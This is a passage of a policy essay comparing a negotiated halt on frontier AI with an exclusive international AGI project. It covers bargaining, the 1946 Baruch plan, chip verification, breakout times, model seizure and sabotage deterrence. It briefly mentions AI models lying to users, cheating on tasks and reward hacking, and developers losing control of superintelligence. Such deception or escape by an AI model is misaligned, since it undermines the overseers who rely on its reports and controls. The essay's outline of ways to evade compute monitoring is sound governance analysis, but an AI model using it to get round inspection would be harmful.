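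A halt and Plan A would begin in much the same way, with a register of chips, inspectors in the data centres and a temporary stop, so governments could start before choosing between them. As Forethought points out, a halt can turn into a managed slowdown much more easily than the reverse, which is a reason to keep chip production frozen until the inspections have been shown to work. But the freeze would reduce AI's contribution to alignment research in those first years, which would be a serious loss if the agreement didn't last much longer.

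## What it costs to reach and run an agreement

Governments spend money on negotiating an agreement, setting up its institutions, running them, and adapting the terms as AI changes. An exclusive project costs more than a treaty in nearly all of these areas, because its members need most of the treaty's inspections and must also agree on what to build. Unlike a treaty, though, the project may earn back some of the money.

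| | Treaty that halts development | Exclusive shared project |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Limits, inspections and penalties | The same, plus shares, sites, staff, secrecy, existing companies and the AI's values |
| Setting up | Finding and registering chips, hiring inspectors | The same, plus building data centres and hiring developers |
| Running | Inspecting sites and policing research | Inspecting outsiders, paying for training runs and guarding the models |
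| Adapting | Changing the limits as methods improve | Changing the limits, admitting members and dividing the shares again |

### What a project has to settle

Negotiators can let a technical body settle many of a treaty's details, such as which research to ban. The founders of a shared project will want to settle more of the terms themselves, because each one affects who controls the AI.

Decisions about sites, staff and secrecy are hard to make separately. Each member wants some of the data centres on its own territory as insurance, but every extra site must be guarded. A mixed staff reassures the members but gives spies more ways in. Forethought accepts that an international project would find it harder to protect its secrets than a purely American one. Under its draft, the finished models would be encrypted and could be unlocked only with the consent of six of the nine founders. This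 would protect the other members against a seizure by the host, but any four founders could keep everyone from using a model that had been very expensive to train.

Existing companies are a problem for both arrangements. A halt would treat them alike, giving all of them a reason to oppose it. A project that hired one of the three leading American developers would give that company a privileged position and make the other two stop their frontier work. The owners of those two would want compensation, and the members would have to decide who paid it.

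Members of a shared project must also agree on which values to give the AI, a question a treaty can leave out. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal, all democracies, could probably agree that a model should refuse to help make biological weapons. They might find it harder to agree whether it should help a citizen organise protests against a member government, or whom it should obey if two members gave it conflicting orders. The disagreements would be wider if China were a full partner. The founders can put off some questions about money, as Intelsat's founders did, but developers have to choose a model's values before anyone uses it.

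### Dividing a prize

States often care about how much they gain compared with a rival as well as how much they gain in total, because a rival that gains more may use the difference against them. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. One simple way to write it is

payoff = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain),

where k is how much the state cares about the gap. Suppose two states are dividing a prize and would each get nothing without a deal. A state will then accept a share of k/(1 + 2k) or more. The values of k in the table are invented.

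| k | Smallest share a state accepts | Largest share its rival can have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 44% | 56% |

As k rises, only a nearly equal division is acceptable to both states, and a state that leads in AI will probably think it deserves more than half. A limit that prevents a catastrophe avoids this difficulty if it benefits both states equally, because k matters only when their gains differ.

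A halt is less neutral in practice, because the leader gives up its chance to pull further ahead. A project's appeal also depends on what would happen without it. If China bought all the equity that Forethought's plan offers to new members, it would have 23 per cent to the American 52. China would be better off than if nobody built AGI only if its k was below about 0.8 (23/29). It would be better off than if the United States built AGI alone and kept everything, whatever its k, because the gap between their shares would be smaller. China might therefore prefer a halt to the project, and the project to losing the race.

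A counterargument is that a prize gives negotiators something to trade. Suppose a halt is worth 3 to China and −1 to the United States, which would lose its lead. The United States would refuse, even though the two countries would gain 2 between them. If they were instead founding a project with the same effects, China could give the United States part of its share. A transfer worth between 1 and 3 would leave both better off if neither cared about relative gains. If both had a k of 1, the transfer would have to be between about 1.7 and 2.3, so a deal would still be possible but harder to find.

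This is an advantage of a project, though treaty negotiators could also offer lower tariffs, chip sales or access to existing models alongside a halt. These would be easier to value than a share in AGI, since both sides already know roughly what they are worth.

### Adding members

A new party to a treaty can sign the same text as the others, but a new member of a shared project needs a share, which must come from another member or from a reserve. Forethought's draft reserves 5 per cent for countries in good standing to divide equally and another 5 per cent for them to divide by population. If every United Nations member other than the founders qualified, the equal part would come to less than 0.03 per cent each. Using a fixed formula spares the founders about 180 separate negotiations, but it gives a small country little to lose by leaving.

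The more governments have to consent, the more likely one is to refuse. If each had a 90 per cent chance of accepting an agreement, and their decisions were independent, two governments would both accept it 81 per cent of the time, and nine would all accept it only 39 per cent of the time. Governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why Forethought wants to start with a small group.

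The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues could begin with two governments, but it would soon have to cover almost every country with a large number of chips. They expect that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The cost of inspection depends more on how many places have chips than on how many governments have signed. To keep the agreement easy to adapt, Scher and colleagues limit how many parties must consent to changes. Forethought's proposed project, with nine founding members, would be easier to negotiate mainly because it leaves out China.

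### The plan to own the atom

In 1946, American officials had to choose between inspecting a dangerous technology and putting it under joint ownership. The State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the group, and Dean Acheson headed the committee above it. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, concluded that inspection alone could not prevent an atomic arms race.

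Their main reason was that countries would use much the same materials and plants for electricity as for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what a government intended. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists. Good scientists wouldn't want such dreary work, and an agency that did no research would soon fail to recognise new methods. Each country would also be tempted to start a secret programme because it suspected the others.

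The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. A uranium mine opened by anyone else would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it.

This reasoning supports an exclusive AI project, since any frontier training run outside it would be a violation. But a halt has the same advantage without joint ownership. The consultants needed an owner because they wanted the reactors to keep running. Their argument is stronger against plans that let several companies train frontier models under common rules, because inspectors must then distinguish permitted runs from forbidden ones. It also counts somewhat against a halt that lets data centres run old models, since the same chips could train new ones. The point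 about expertise applies to any inspectors who don't build frontier AI.

Joint ownership also raised many of the questions that an AI project would face. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) lists compensation for the owners of raw materials, the initial financing, the location of plants and the price of the electricity they produced. The consultants left most of these to later negotiators, but they wanted the plants and stockpiles spread among countries because they thought no guards could stop a host country from seizing a plant. If one country seized those on its territory, others would have their own, and the seizing country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

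With AI, the other members would get no such warning. A host that seized a data centre containing a finished model could use the model immediately unless the other members could disable it. Spreading the sites across countries would also help less, because an idle bomb plant in another country is still a counterweight, but a data centre is one only if it has a copy of the model.

### What Baruch changed and why he failed

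President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch insisted on changing it first. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that mining interests lobbied him against international ownership of the mines, and that one executive warned it would upset wages and be very difficult to manage. Baruch's team replaced "ownership" with "dominion", a vaguer word that left room for private companies.

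Baruch also put much more weight on punishment. The original report had relied on transparency and cooperation to enforce the rules, according to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In his June 1946 speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded swift penalties and said that no great power should be able to veto its own punishment. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

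Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, the veto would remain, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. In December 1946, the American plan received ten votes in the UN's atomic commission. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

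Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, argue that Baruch's plan would have failed for any of several reasons, including the order of its steps. It began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States could have withdrawn after seeing the results. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium supply, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

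Inspections were another obstacle, because any thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have exposed secrets that the Soviet government thought vital to its survival. Support for an agreement was also weak on both sides. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw the bomb as a source of diplomatic power, while Stalin was already determined to build his own. Secrecy also made sensible planning harder. In January 1946, one group of American war planners assumed the country had 196 bombs when it had about seven.

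Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. Baruch and his critics argued for months about the veto, although the only real response to a great power that broke the agreement would have been to threaten war, with or without a vote. It mattered more to the United States that it would lose nearly all of its advantage in atomic energy once the plan was fully working, as the consultants had admitted in a passage that Atomic Archive also reproduces.

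The plan still has admirers, including Guerreschi, who leads a coalition named after it that wants Trump and Xi to negotiate an AI treaty. Others take its failure as a warning. One lesson in Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) is that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty.

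Both explanations are plausible, but the episode is weak evidence that a treaty is easier to reach than a joint project. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", but he also rejected the proposed inspections as incompatible with sovereignty. His own plan, a ban without joint ownership, failed too. Either arrangement was unlikely to succeed while the United States valued its lead and the Soviet Union was determined to catch up.

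### The unequal bargain of 1968

The United Nations dissolved its atomic commission in 1952. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957 with what *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes as a series of partial measures. The agency's inspections became part of a wider bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968.

That treaty gives its members unequal rights. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The negotiators could therefore offer peaceful technology in exchange for limits on weapons, without requiring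 joint ownership.

The inequality made the treaty easier to reach, because the two strongest countries didn't have to give up any weapons first. It has also caused lasting resentment, as countries without weapons complain that the five haven't disarmed. France and China joined only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew. Even so, nearly every country belongs, and only nine have nuclear weapons. The consultants of 1946 thought inspection by itself was hopeless, so this is a considerable success for inspection, though powerful governments and controls on nuclear exports have always supported the treaty.

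Waiting for a more modest agreement was dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the number of atomic bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. If a few years of unrestricted AI development could produce a superintelligence that nobody controls, governments may not have two decades to find a compromise.

An AI treaty with the same structure would let the United States and China keep building frontier models while everyone else stopped. It might be easier to negotiate than a full halt, but the main race, between those two countries, would continue. The SALT agreements, which began in 1972, are a closer precedent for a halt because the two superpowers accepted limits on their own missiles. ControlAI cites them as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. But by then each side could already retaliate after a nuclear attack, so the limits threatened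 neither side's basic security.

### What does not carry over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear talks are a single case and list many ways in which AI differs. Perhaps the most important difference for negotiators is that extra nuclear weapons are much less useful once a country can reliably retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful to a state. States may therefore worry about relative gains for longer, which makes it particularly hard to agree on shares in a project.

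Governments owned and paid for early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI and already sell it throughout the economy. Countries would therefore have to give up more for either a treaty or a shared project. In 1946, nobody knew whether atomic power would be worth much, so countries could give up control of it without losing an existing industry.

The dangers were also easier to see in 1946, because the negotiators had just lived through a world war and knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the risk of an AI accident can seem subtle or far-fetched by comparison. Recent incidents have made it less abstract, but none has come close to the destruction of a city. But Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about one another and have more compatible economic systems than the United States and the Soviet Union did, which should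 make bargaining somewhat easier.

A compute threshold could easily repeat a mistake from 1946. The consultants hoped that countries could safely run their own reactors on "denatured" fuel, mixed with other material that made it unsuitable for bombs. They admitted that new methods might overcome this, and Baruch told the United Nations that the public had overestimated it. Wu, writing 25 years later, found that nobody had yet shown it to work. Uranium also turned up in unexpected places. A compute threshold relies on a similar hope that a technical boundary will keep separating safe work from dangerous work. Someone must keep moving that boundary, as the consultants recognised in their own field, so it would be a mistake to sign an agreement that was difficult to amend.

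### The financial costs

Training is the most expensive part of a shared project. If the largest run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as MacAskill projects, the bigger runs he wants the project to fund could cost $3 trillion to $10 trillion.

The table shows how the paying shareholders would split the cost of a trillion-dollar run, assuming that countries in good standing get their 10 per cent free.

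| | All the remaining equity sells | None of it sells |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $578 billion | $776 billion |
| The other eight founders together | $167 billion | $224 billion |
| New investors | $256 billion | Nothing |

The eight members would pay an average of $21 billion to $28 billion each, or ten times as much for a $10 trillion run. Some of this would replace money that private companies would have spent anyway, and the project could earn it back by selling access to its models. But the members would have to pay long before they knew whether the investment had succeeded, and a member that ran short of money could delay the whole project.

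A halt would save most of the money that companies now spend on training. The largest run that Scher and colleagues' draft normally permits costs about a million dollars, a millionth of MacAskill's projected figure. Governments would have to pay to hire inspectors, buy monitoring equipment and move chips, but companies and their shareholders would lose more. If a halt cut Nvidia's 2025 value of about $4 trillion by a quarter, its shareholders would lose a trillion dollars. Other chipmakers, AI developers and data-centre builders would lose money too.

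That trillion differs from a trillion spent on training. Training uses up electricity, chips and the time of skilled people, who could have done something else. A fall in share prices reflects profits that investors no longer expect, and the people and factories would still be available for other work. Many chips would also keep earning money by running existing models. But sudden losses on that scale could still cause a recession, especially if companies had borrowed heavily to build data centres they could no longer fill.

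Share prices also leave out what users would lose. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, output eventually grows by about 85 per cent in a year. World output is already above $100 trillion a year, so missing one such year would cost far more than a $10 trillion training run. But this loss counts as a cost of the halt only if the growth would have come without a catastrophe, which supporters of a halt doubt. A cautious project would also delay some of these benefits, and its ban would impose losses on every developer it didn't hire.

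Governments would at least see the cost of a project and vote on it, but much of the cost of a halt would fall on a few companies that knew what they stood to lose and had strong reason to lobby against it. In 1946, mining companies with far less at stake helped to remove international ownership of their mines from the American plan before negotiations began.

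## How cheating would be found and deterred

A government could cheat on an AI agreement by secretly training forbidden models where it hoped inspectors wouldn't look, or by openly breaking the agreement and trying to finish before anyone could stop it. Both could happen under a treaty or under a shared project that bans its rivals. The state that hosts a shared project's data centres, or some of the project's own staff, could also seize its models. A halt avoids this danger because the parties own no joint models.

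No system of checks will catch every breach. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes the more modest aim of making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

### Finding a secret project

Inspectors would mostly look for chips. Scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) argue that frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing power, and that large concentrations of it are detectable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends tracking chips rather than searching for hidden data centres, because a cheat could spread one training run over many small sites. It is the main source for this table.

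| Method | What works now | What needs development | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Counting new chips at the factory | Tracing chips that smugglers have already moved | Customers and production volumes |
| Chips that prove their location | Little that a state couldn't defeat | Secret keys that nobody can extract | A chip's rough location |
| Power use and satellite images | Finding large data centres | Finding small or disguised ones | Very little |
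| Inspections | Counting chips and installing cameras | Reliable ways to identify each chip | The size and layout of a site |
| Monitoring what chips do | Limits on connections between chips, with inspectors on site | Trusted devices, and trusted places to re-run work | Code, model weights and users' data |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Interviews and spying | Safe channels for staff in closed countries | Trade secrets and the identity of sources |

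**Production and sales records.** Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors stationed there could count every new one. They could ignore ordinary computers because hundreds of small chips work far less well together than their combined speed suggests, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out. Chips that have already left the factory are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power.

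**Location checks.** A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre covers about 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. If a government extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

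**Power use and satellite images.** Large data centres are hard to hide. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI estimates the capacity of American sites from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and aerial pictures of cooling equipment. One of these sites, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, uses 691 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such pictures as one check among several. The pictures would be much less useful for finding small sites. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so 5,000 of them would use about 7 megawatts, no more than many factories. A government could spread 100,000 chips across twenty sites of that size without any building standing out.

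Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. But smugglers have already learned to deceive inspectors who announce their visits. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US congressional committee cites an investigation which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other equipment before an inspection. Inspectors would need to arrive at short notice and test the chips instead of reading serial numbers.

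**Monitoring what chips do.** Most chips would go on running existing models, and inspectors would have to distinguish this from training. One way is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Users' questions and a model's answers are small, whereas chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. Suppose each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, which is probably enough to answer questions. A full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would then take about 28 hours to send. Scher and Thiergart think operators could impose such limits with minor changes to existing technology and without showing anyone their code.

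A cheater could compress the updates and send them less often. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, compressed their updates by a factor of 146 and sent them only once every 30 steps. If the same methods worked for a trillion-weight model, and each step took ten seconds, the limit would make training about ten times slower. That would be a serious handicap, but a patient government might accept it.

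Inspectors could also re-run a random sample of a data centre's declared work to see whether the results matched. If they re-ran one job in 1,000, a cheat who had disguised 1,000 forbidden jobs would have about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of escaping detection. With 5,000 forbidden jobs, the chance would fall below 1 per cent. A small sample would therefore be enough to expose a large training run, as long as the operator couldn't leave jobs out of the records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only totals, such as the share of computing power used for training, would not be enough.

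The re-run requires the model and sometimes users' data. Both governments would have to trust that the building and its equipment leaked nothing, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, could show that a result was correct without revealing the model, but the proof still takes far more computing power than the original work.

Intelligence gathering and whistleblowing need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for checking many kinds of claim, such as how a developer trained a model or how many chips a factory made. These methods would work less well in a country where people could be imprisoned for talking to an inspector, so the United States would probably learn less from Chinese staff than China would from American staff. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants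 intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation.

Several weak detection methods can be strong when used together. In the earlier invented example of a treaty, complying was the better choice if cheats had at least a 40 per cent chance of being caught in time. Three independent methods that each had a 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat would together have a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³). But the methods are not fully independent, because a government that kept its project small would make it harder to find with any of them.

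All the methods that rely on chips would also fail if someone found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. A commenter on *AI 2040* argues that if Chinese officials were posted in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, both governments would learn of the discovery, and each could use it without the other knowing.

### What Plan A's figures rest on

According to the summary of the AI Futures Project's Plan A in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and checks might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Meta had spent $18 billion on its Prometheus data centre when 404 Media described it, so at those rates checks there would have cost between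 $18 million and $180 million.

The 99 per cent figure is an estimate, close to the 98.5 per cent of existing chips that the group thinks governments could trace. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most chips are in enormous sites that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead governments to the rest. The group estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts only a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan competently.

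The smuggling estimates suggest that tracing could be harder. If China has about 15 per cent of the world's computing power, as in the estimate quoted earlier, and smugglers supplied a third of that, smuggled chips provide about 5 per cent of the world total. Many may be in large data centres that China would declare, where inspectors could count them. But inspectors could not rely on sales records to work out how many were missing.

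The cost figures are less certain still, because they include equipment that nobody has finished developing. A rougher guess, from Astral Codex Ten, is that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent. Even if the true cost were ten times the group's highest figure, checks would add only a tenth to the price of a data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Time is a more serious problem. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that in less than two years engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and check its memory. In 2026, *Introducing Plan A* estimated that the technology for monitoring data centres was one to two years away, and the Institute for Progress was still calling for somebody to build a fully verifiable data centre. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes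 that by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet. He also rejects the claim that the plan requires no trust, because the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, and each other's willingness not to use inspections for spying.

Inspectors with enough access can often do the same job as the equipment, so governments don't have to wait for it. An agreement signed soon would therefore be feasible, but it would be more intrusive than a later one and would expose more of the secrets that make governments reluctant to sign.

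### How fast a government could break out

Breakout time is how long a government would need to reach the forbidden capability after it stopped complying. The other parties can stop it only if they notice, decide what to do and act within that time. The next table shows the training time for several stocks of chips, under the same favourable assumptions under which sixteen H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations.

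| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.3 days | 234 days | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 660,000 | 25 minutes | 1.8 days | 18 days |

A halt that leaves chips in place also leaves the buildings, the power supply and the engineers. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government accused of cheating has five days to explain itself. In that time, 100,000 chips in one data centre could do more than forty times the training that the draft allows. That wouldn't necessarily produce superintelligence, because the government might need many attempts, as well as methods that nobody had developed during the halt. Its researchers would also be out of practice after several years. Training on chips scattered across secret sites would take longer than the table suggests.

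A shared project would leave its host in a much better position to break out. The project's staff would know the latest methods, and its finished models would already be at the frontier. Whoever seized the models could use them immediately, including to develop their successors. A state that left without seizing anything would also have a shorter breakout time if its citizens had worked on the project and brought home what they had learned.

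Detection must be even faster if an agreement lets chips accumulate, as Plan A does. Forethought warns that if the other side needed several days to confirm a breach, the violator might finish first, or copy its weights and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres. The violator could also use millions of expert-level AIs to search for flaws in the monitoring system, so Forethought proposes making all AIs refuse such work.

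Governments could lengthen the breakout time by destroying chips or replacing them with ones that can run models but not train them. Scher and Thiergart list such chips among the technologies engineers need to start developing early. These chips would do little against a host that had seized a finished model, since the host would mainly need to run the model.

### Could a host seize a shared project?

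MacAskill's proposed project has three safeguards against seizure by the United States: half its computing power is outside the country, partners can switch off the chips, and no member can unlock the model weights alone.

Spreading the data centres over several countries is the weakest of these measures. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more computing power makes progress five times faster. If so, a host that kept only half of the project's chips would still work at about 62 per cent of full speed, and a year's progress would take nineteen and a half months. The United States could make up the difference with chips from its own companies. The partners would have the other half, but could compete only if they also had a copy of the model and people who knew how to improve it.

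Switches that disable chips could do more. Plan A describes one version in which American chips stop working unless they regularly receive an encrypted message from China, and Chinese chips depend on messages from the United States in the same way. In a joint project, the host's chips could depend on messages from its partners. A host that planned a seizure would try to disable the switches beforehand, and the United States would be well placed to do so because American companies design most of the chips. The partners would therefore want their own engineers to follow the design process and take apart randomly chosen chips. They would also have to be willing to switch off systems that their own economies might depend on.

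Dividing the weights protects a model in storage, since six of the nine founders must agree to unlock it. But the chips have to decrypt the model to run it, and the host controls the building they are in. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from everyone else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

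The members could keep the complete model out of any one country by running half of its layers in America and half in Europe. Each token (a word fragment) would then require a signal to cross the Atlantic and return, which takes about 0.07 seconds, so an answer of 10,000 tokens would take almost twelve minutes longer. That delay is tolerable for some research but not for most commercial uses. A host that seized its half might also be able to retrain the missing half for less than the cost of a new model.

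Members could also put the data centres where the most powerful member has no troops. Under Plan A, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. A joint project would have to keep its data centres out of the United States altogether, which American officials would be unlikely to accept. Forethought warns that a violator could still fly in soldiers to defend its data centres, and suggests banning its forces from the surrounding region. The arrangement also becomes difficult with three strong parties. If European data centres were within China's reach, for instance, the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European breakout, and China and Europe might break out together.

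If the United States had spent months preparing a seizure, these safeguards would at best delay it by days or weeks and make it obvious to everyone. That would help only if the partners could respond in that time.

Split keys and switches would work much better against staff than against a state, because a small group of insiders doesn't control an army or a chip industry. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) treats personnel, the hardware supply chain and the chain of command as separate security problems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a project run by the US government, and an international project could adopt them too. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to block the training of a new model or an expansion of what an AI system is allowed to do. Employees could object anonymously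 through a representative and would be protected from retaliation. Leaders would have a plan ready for an attempted takeover from within.

Warnings would have to travel quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In a joint project, a warning that someone was seizing the project should go to every member government, since the leaders of the host country might be behind the seizure and a board could not stop them if they sent in soldiers.

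### Penalties and rewards

Sanctions and cuts to the chip supply would take effect too slowly to stop a breakout, so they can work only by deterring governments from starting one.

| What a cheat would lose or suffer | How soon it would hurt | Whom it would deter most |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, through sanctions | Months or years | States that depend on trade with the members |
| New chips | As existing chips wear out | States that can't make their own |
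| Access to the members' AI | At once | States without frontier models |
| Equity in a shared project | At once | Members that couldn't seize the project |
| Its data centres, through sabotage | Hours or days | Any state, if it believes the threat |

Scher and colleagues would use sanctions and visa bans against governments that refuse to cooperate, and would offer protection and access to AI infrastructure to those that join. These incentives should be enough for most countries, but they are much weaker against the United States and China, which have their own models and could retaliate against sanctions. China also makes some of its own chips.

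A shared project can reward its members better than a halt can, because its models keep improving, so members have more to lose by leaving. Under a halt, members share access only to old models, which a country may already have copied. But equity and access won't deter a host that thinks it can seize the whole project. If it succeeded, it could also stop paying the other shareholders.

### The threat of sabotage

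Sabotage is the only penalty that might stop a great power in time. Supporters of the doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think states are already close to deterring one another this way. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on the most powerful AI, its rivals would first disrupt its training runs covertly and, if that failed, physically damage its data centres. Because every state would know this, none would try. To keep the threat stable, governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happened inside them to avoid false alarms.

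Plan A makes the threat part of the agreement, since each side can destroy the other's new data centres. Critics doubt that either version would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares a breach of an AI agreement to a launch that nobody could confirm until a quarrelsome panel of experts agreed it had happened. A leader who had to act within hours on such evidence might destroy a lawful data centre or wait too long. The paper also raises the concern that governments would use the ability to destroy data centres for other purposes. China might decide, for example, that it would gain by destroying both countries' chips if the American economy depended on them more.

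Forethought's main objection is that a government that discovered a breach might not want to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. In Plan A, the same fear would protect a cheat. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying American data centres would mean losing its own, and it might also end up further behind. In the scenario, China has 20 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35 per cent. If both lost everything exposed to attack, they would have to use older chips kept in storage, of which the United States would hold 80 per cent and China 8 per cent. China's computing power would fall from more than half of the American level to a tenth of it.

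China would therefore carry out the threat only if it feared an uncontrolled AI more than losing the race. Forethought mentions a possible remedy, in which highly reliable AI systems would bomb a violator's data centres without asking a human. That would make the threat more believable, but a mistake by those systems could start a war, and governments would have to trust AI with lethal force before they had solved alignment.

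The threat could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think carefully designed deterrence might help discourage racing, but they warn that a state has a reason to attack early if it believes AGI would let a rival dominate it and the rival can't credibly promise not to. A project that excluded China would fit this description closely. It would be openly trying to get far ahead, and its few large sites would be obvious targets. A halt that included both countries would give neither side a frontier project to attack, unless one of them found, or thought it had found, a secret one.

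## Safety and the concentration of power

Either agreement could end badly even if every state complied. A halt would prevent anyone from building the most dangerous models, but researchers would still have to work out how to align superintelligence before anyone could safely build it. An exclusive project would let a single developer set its own pace without fear of rivals, but that developer might lose control of the superintelligence it was trying to build, or give a few people control over everyone else.

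### How much depends on alignment

Which arrangement is safer depends on how hard alignment is, and on whether researchers need stronger models to solve it.

| | Halt | Exclusive project |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is fairly easy | People wait years for benefits they could safely have had | The project probably succeeds, even with some mistakes |
| It is hard, but existing models are enough to study it | Researchers get the time they need | Stronger models add danger and little knowledge |
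| It is hard, and researchers need stronger models | Research stalls, and the halt may collapse first | The project has the better chance, if it stops when it should |
| Nobody can solve it for decades | A halt is the safest course for as long as it lasts | The project ends in disaster unless it gives up |

Nobody knows which row is right. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic as saying the difficulty could be anything "from very easy to impossible". She wants a centralised project to keep measuring it. It would be a good sign if methods for reducing deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well) kept working as models grew. Scher and colleagues already see bad signs, because developers can't reliably stop today's models from lying to users or cheating on tasks.

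A simple model shows how the questions interact. Under a halt, let s be the yearly rate at which researchers might solve alignment, and c the yearly rate at which the agreement might collapse. The chance that the solution comes first is s/(s + c). A project's stronger models might make the research m times faster, but they would add a yearly risk of disaster, d. The project's chance is therefore ms/(ms + c + d), and it does better than the halt if

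m > 1 + d/c.

Suppose s is 5 per cent and c is 7 per cent, which is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of how quickly a slowdown would decay. The halt then has a 42 per cent chance of success. The table gives the shared project's chance.

| Yearly risk of disaster | Research no faster | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 56% | 71% |
| 7% | 26% | 42% | 59% |
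| 20% | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The condition doesn't depend on s, so a harder problem lowers both chances but favours a halt only if it also makes stronger models more dangerous or less useful to researchers. How long an agreement can last matters a great deal. If c were only 1 per cent, a project with a 7 per cent yearly risk would have to make research more than eight times as fast. This is part of the disagreement between MIRI's proposal, which calls for a halt that can last for decades, and Plan A, which expects any agreement to decay.

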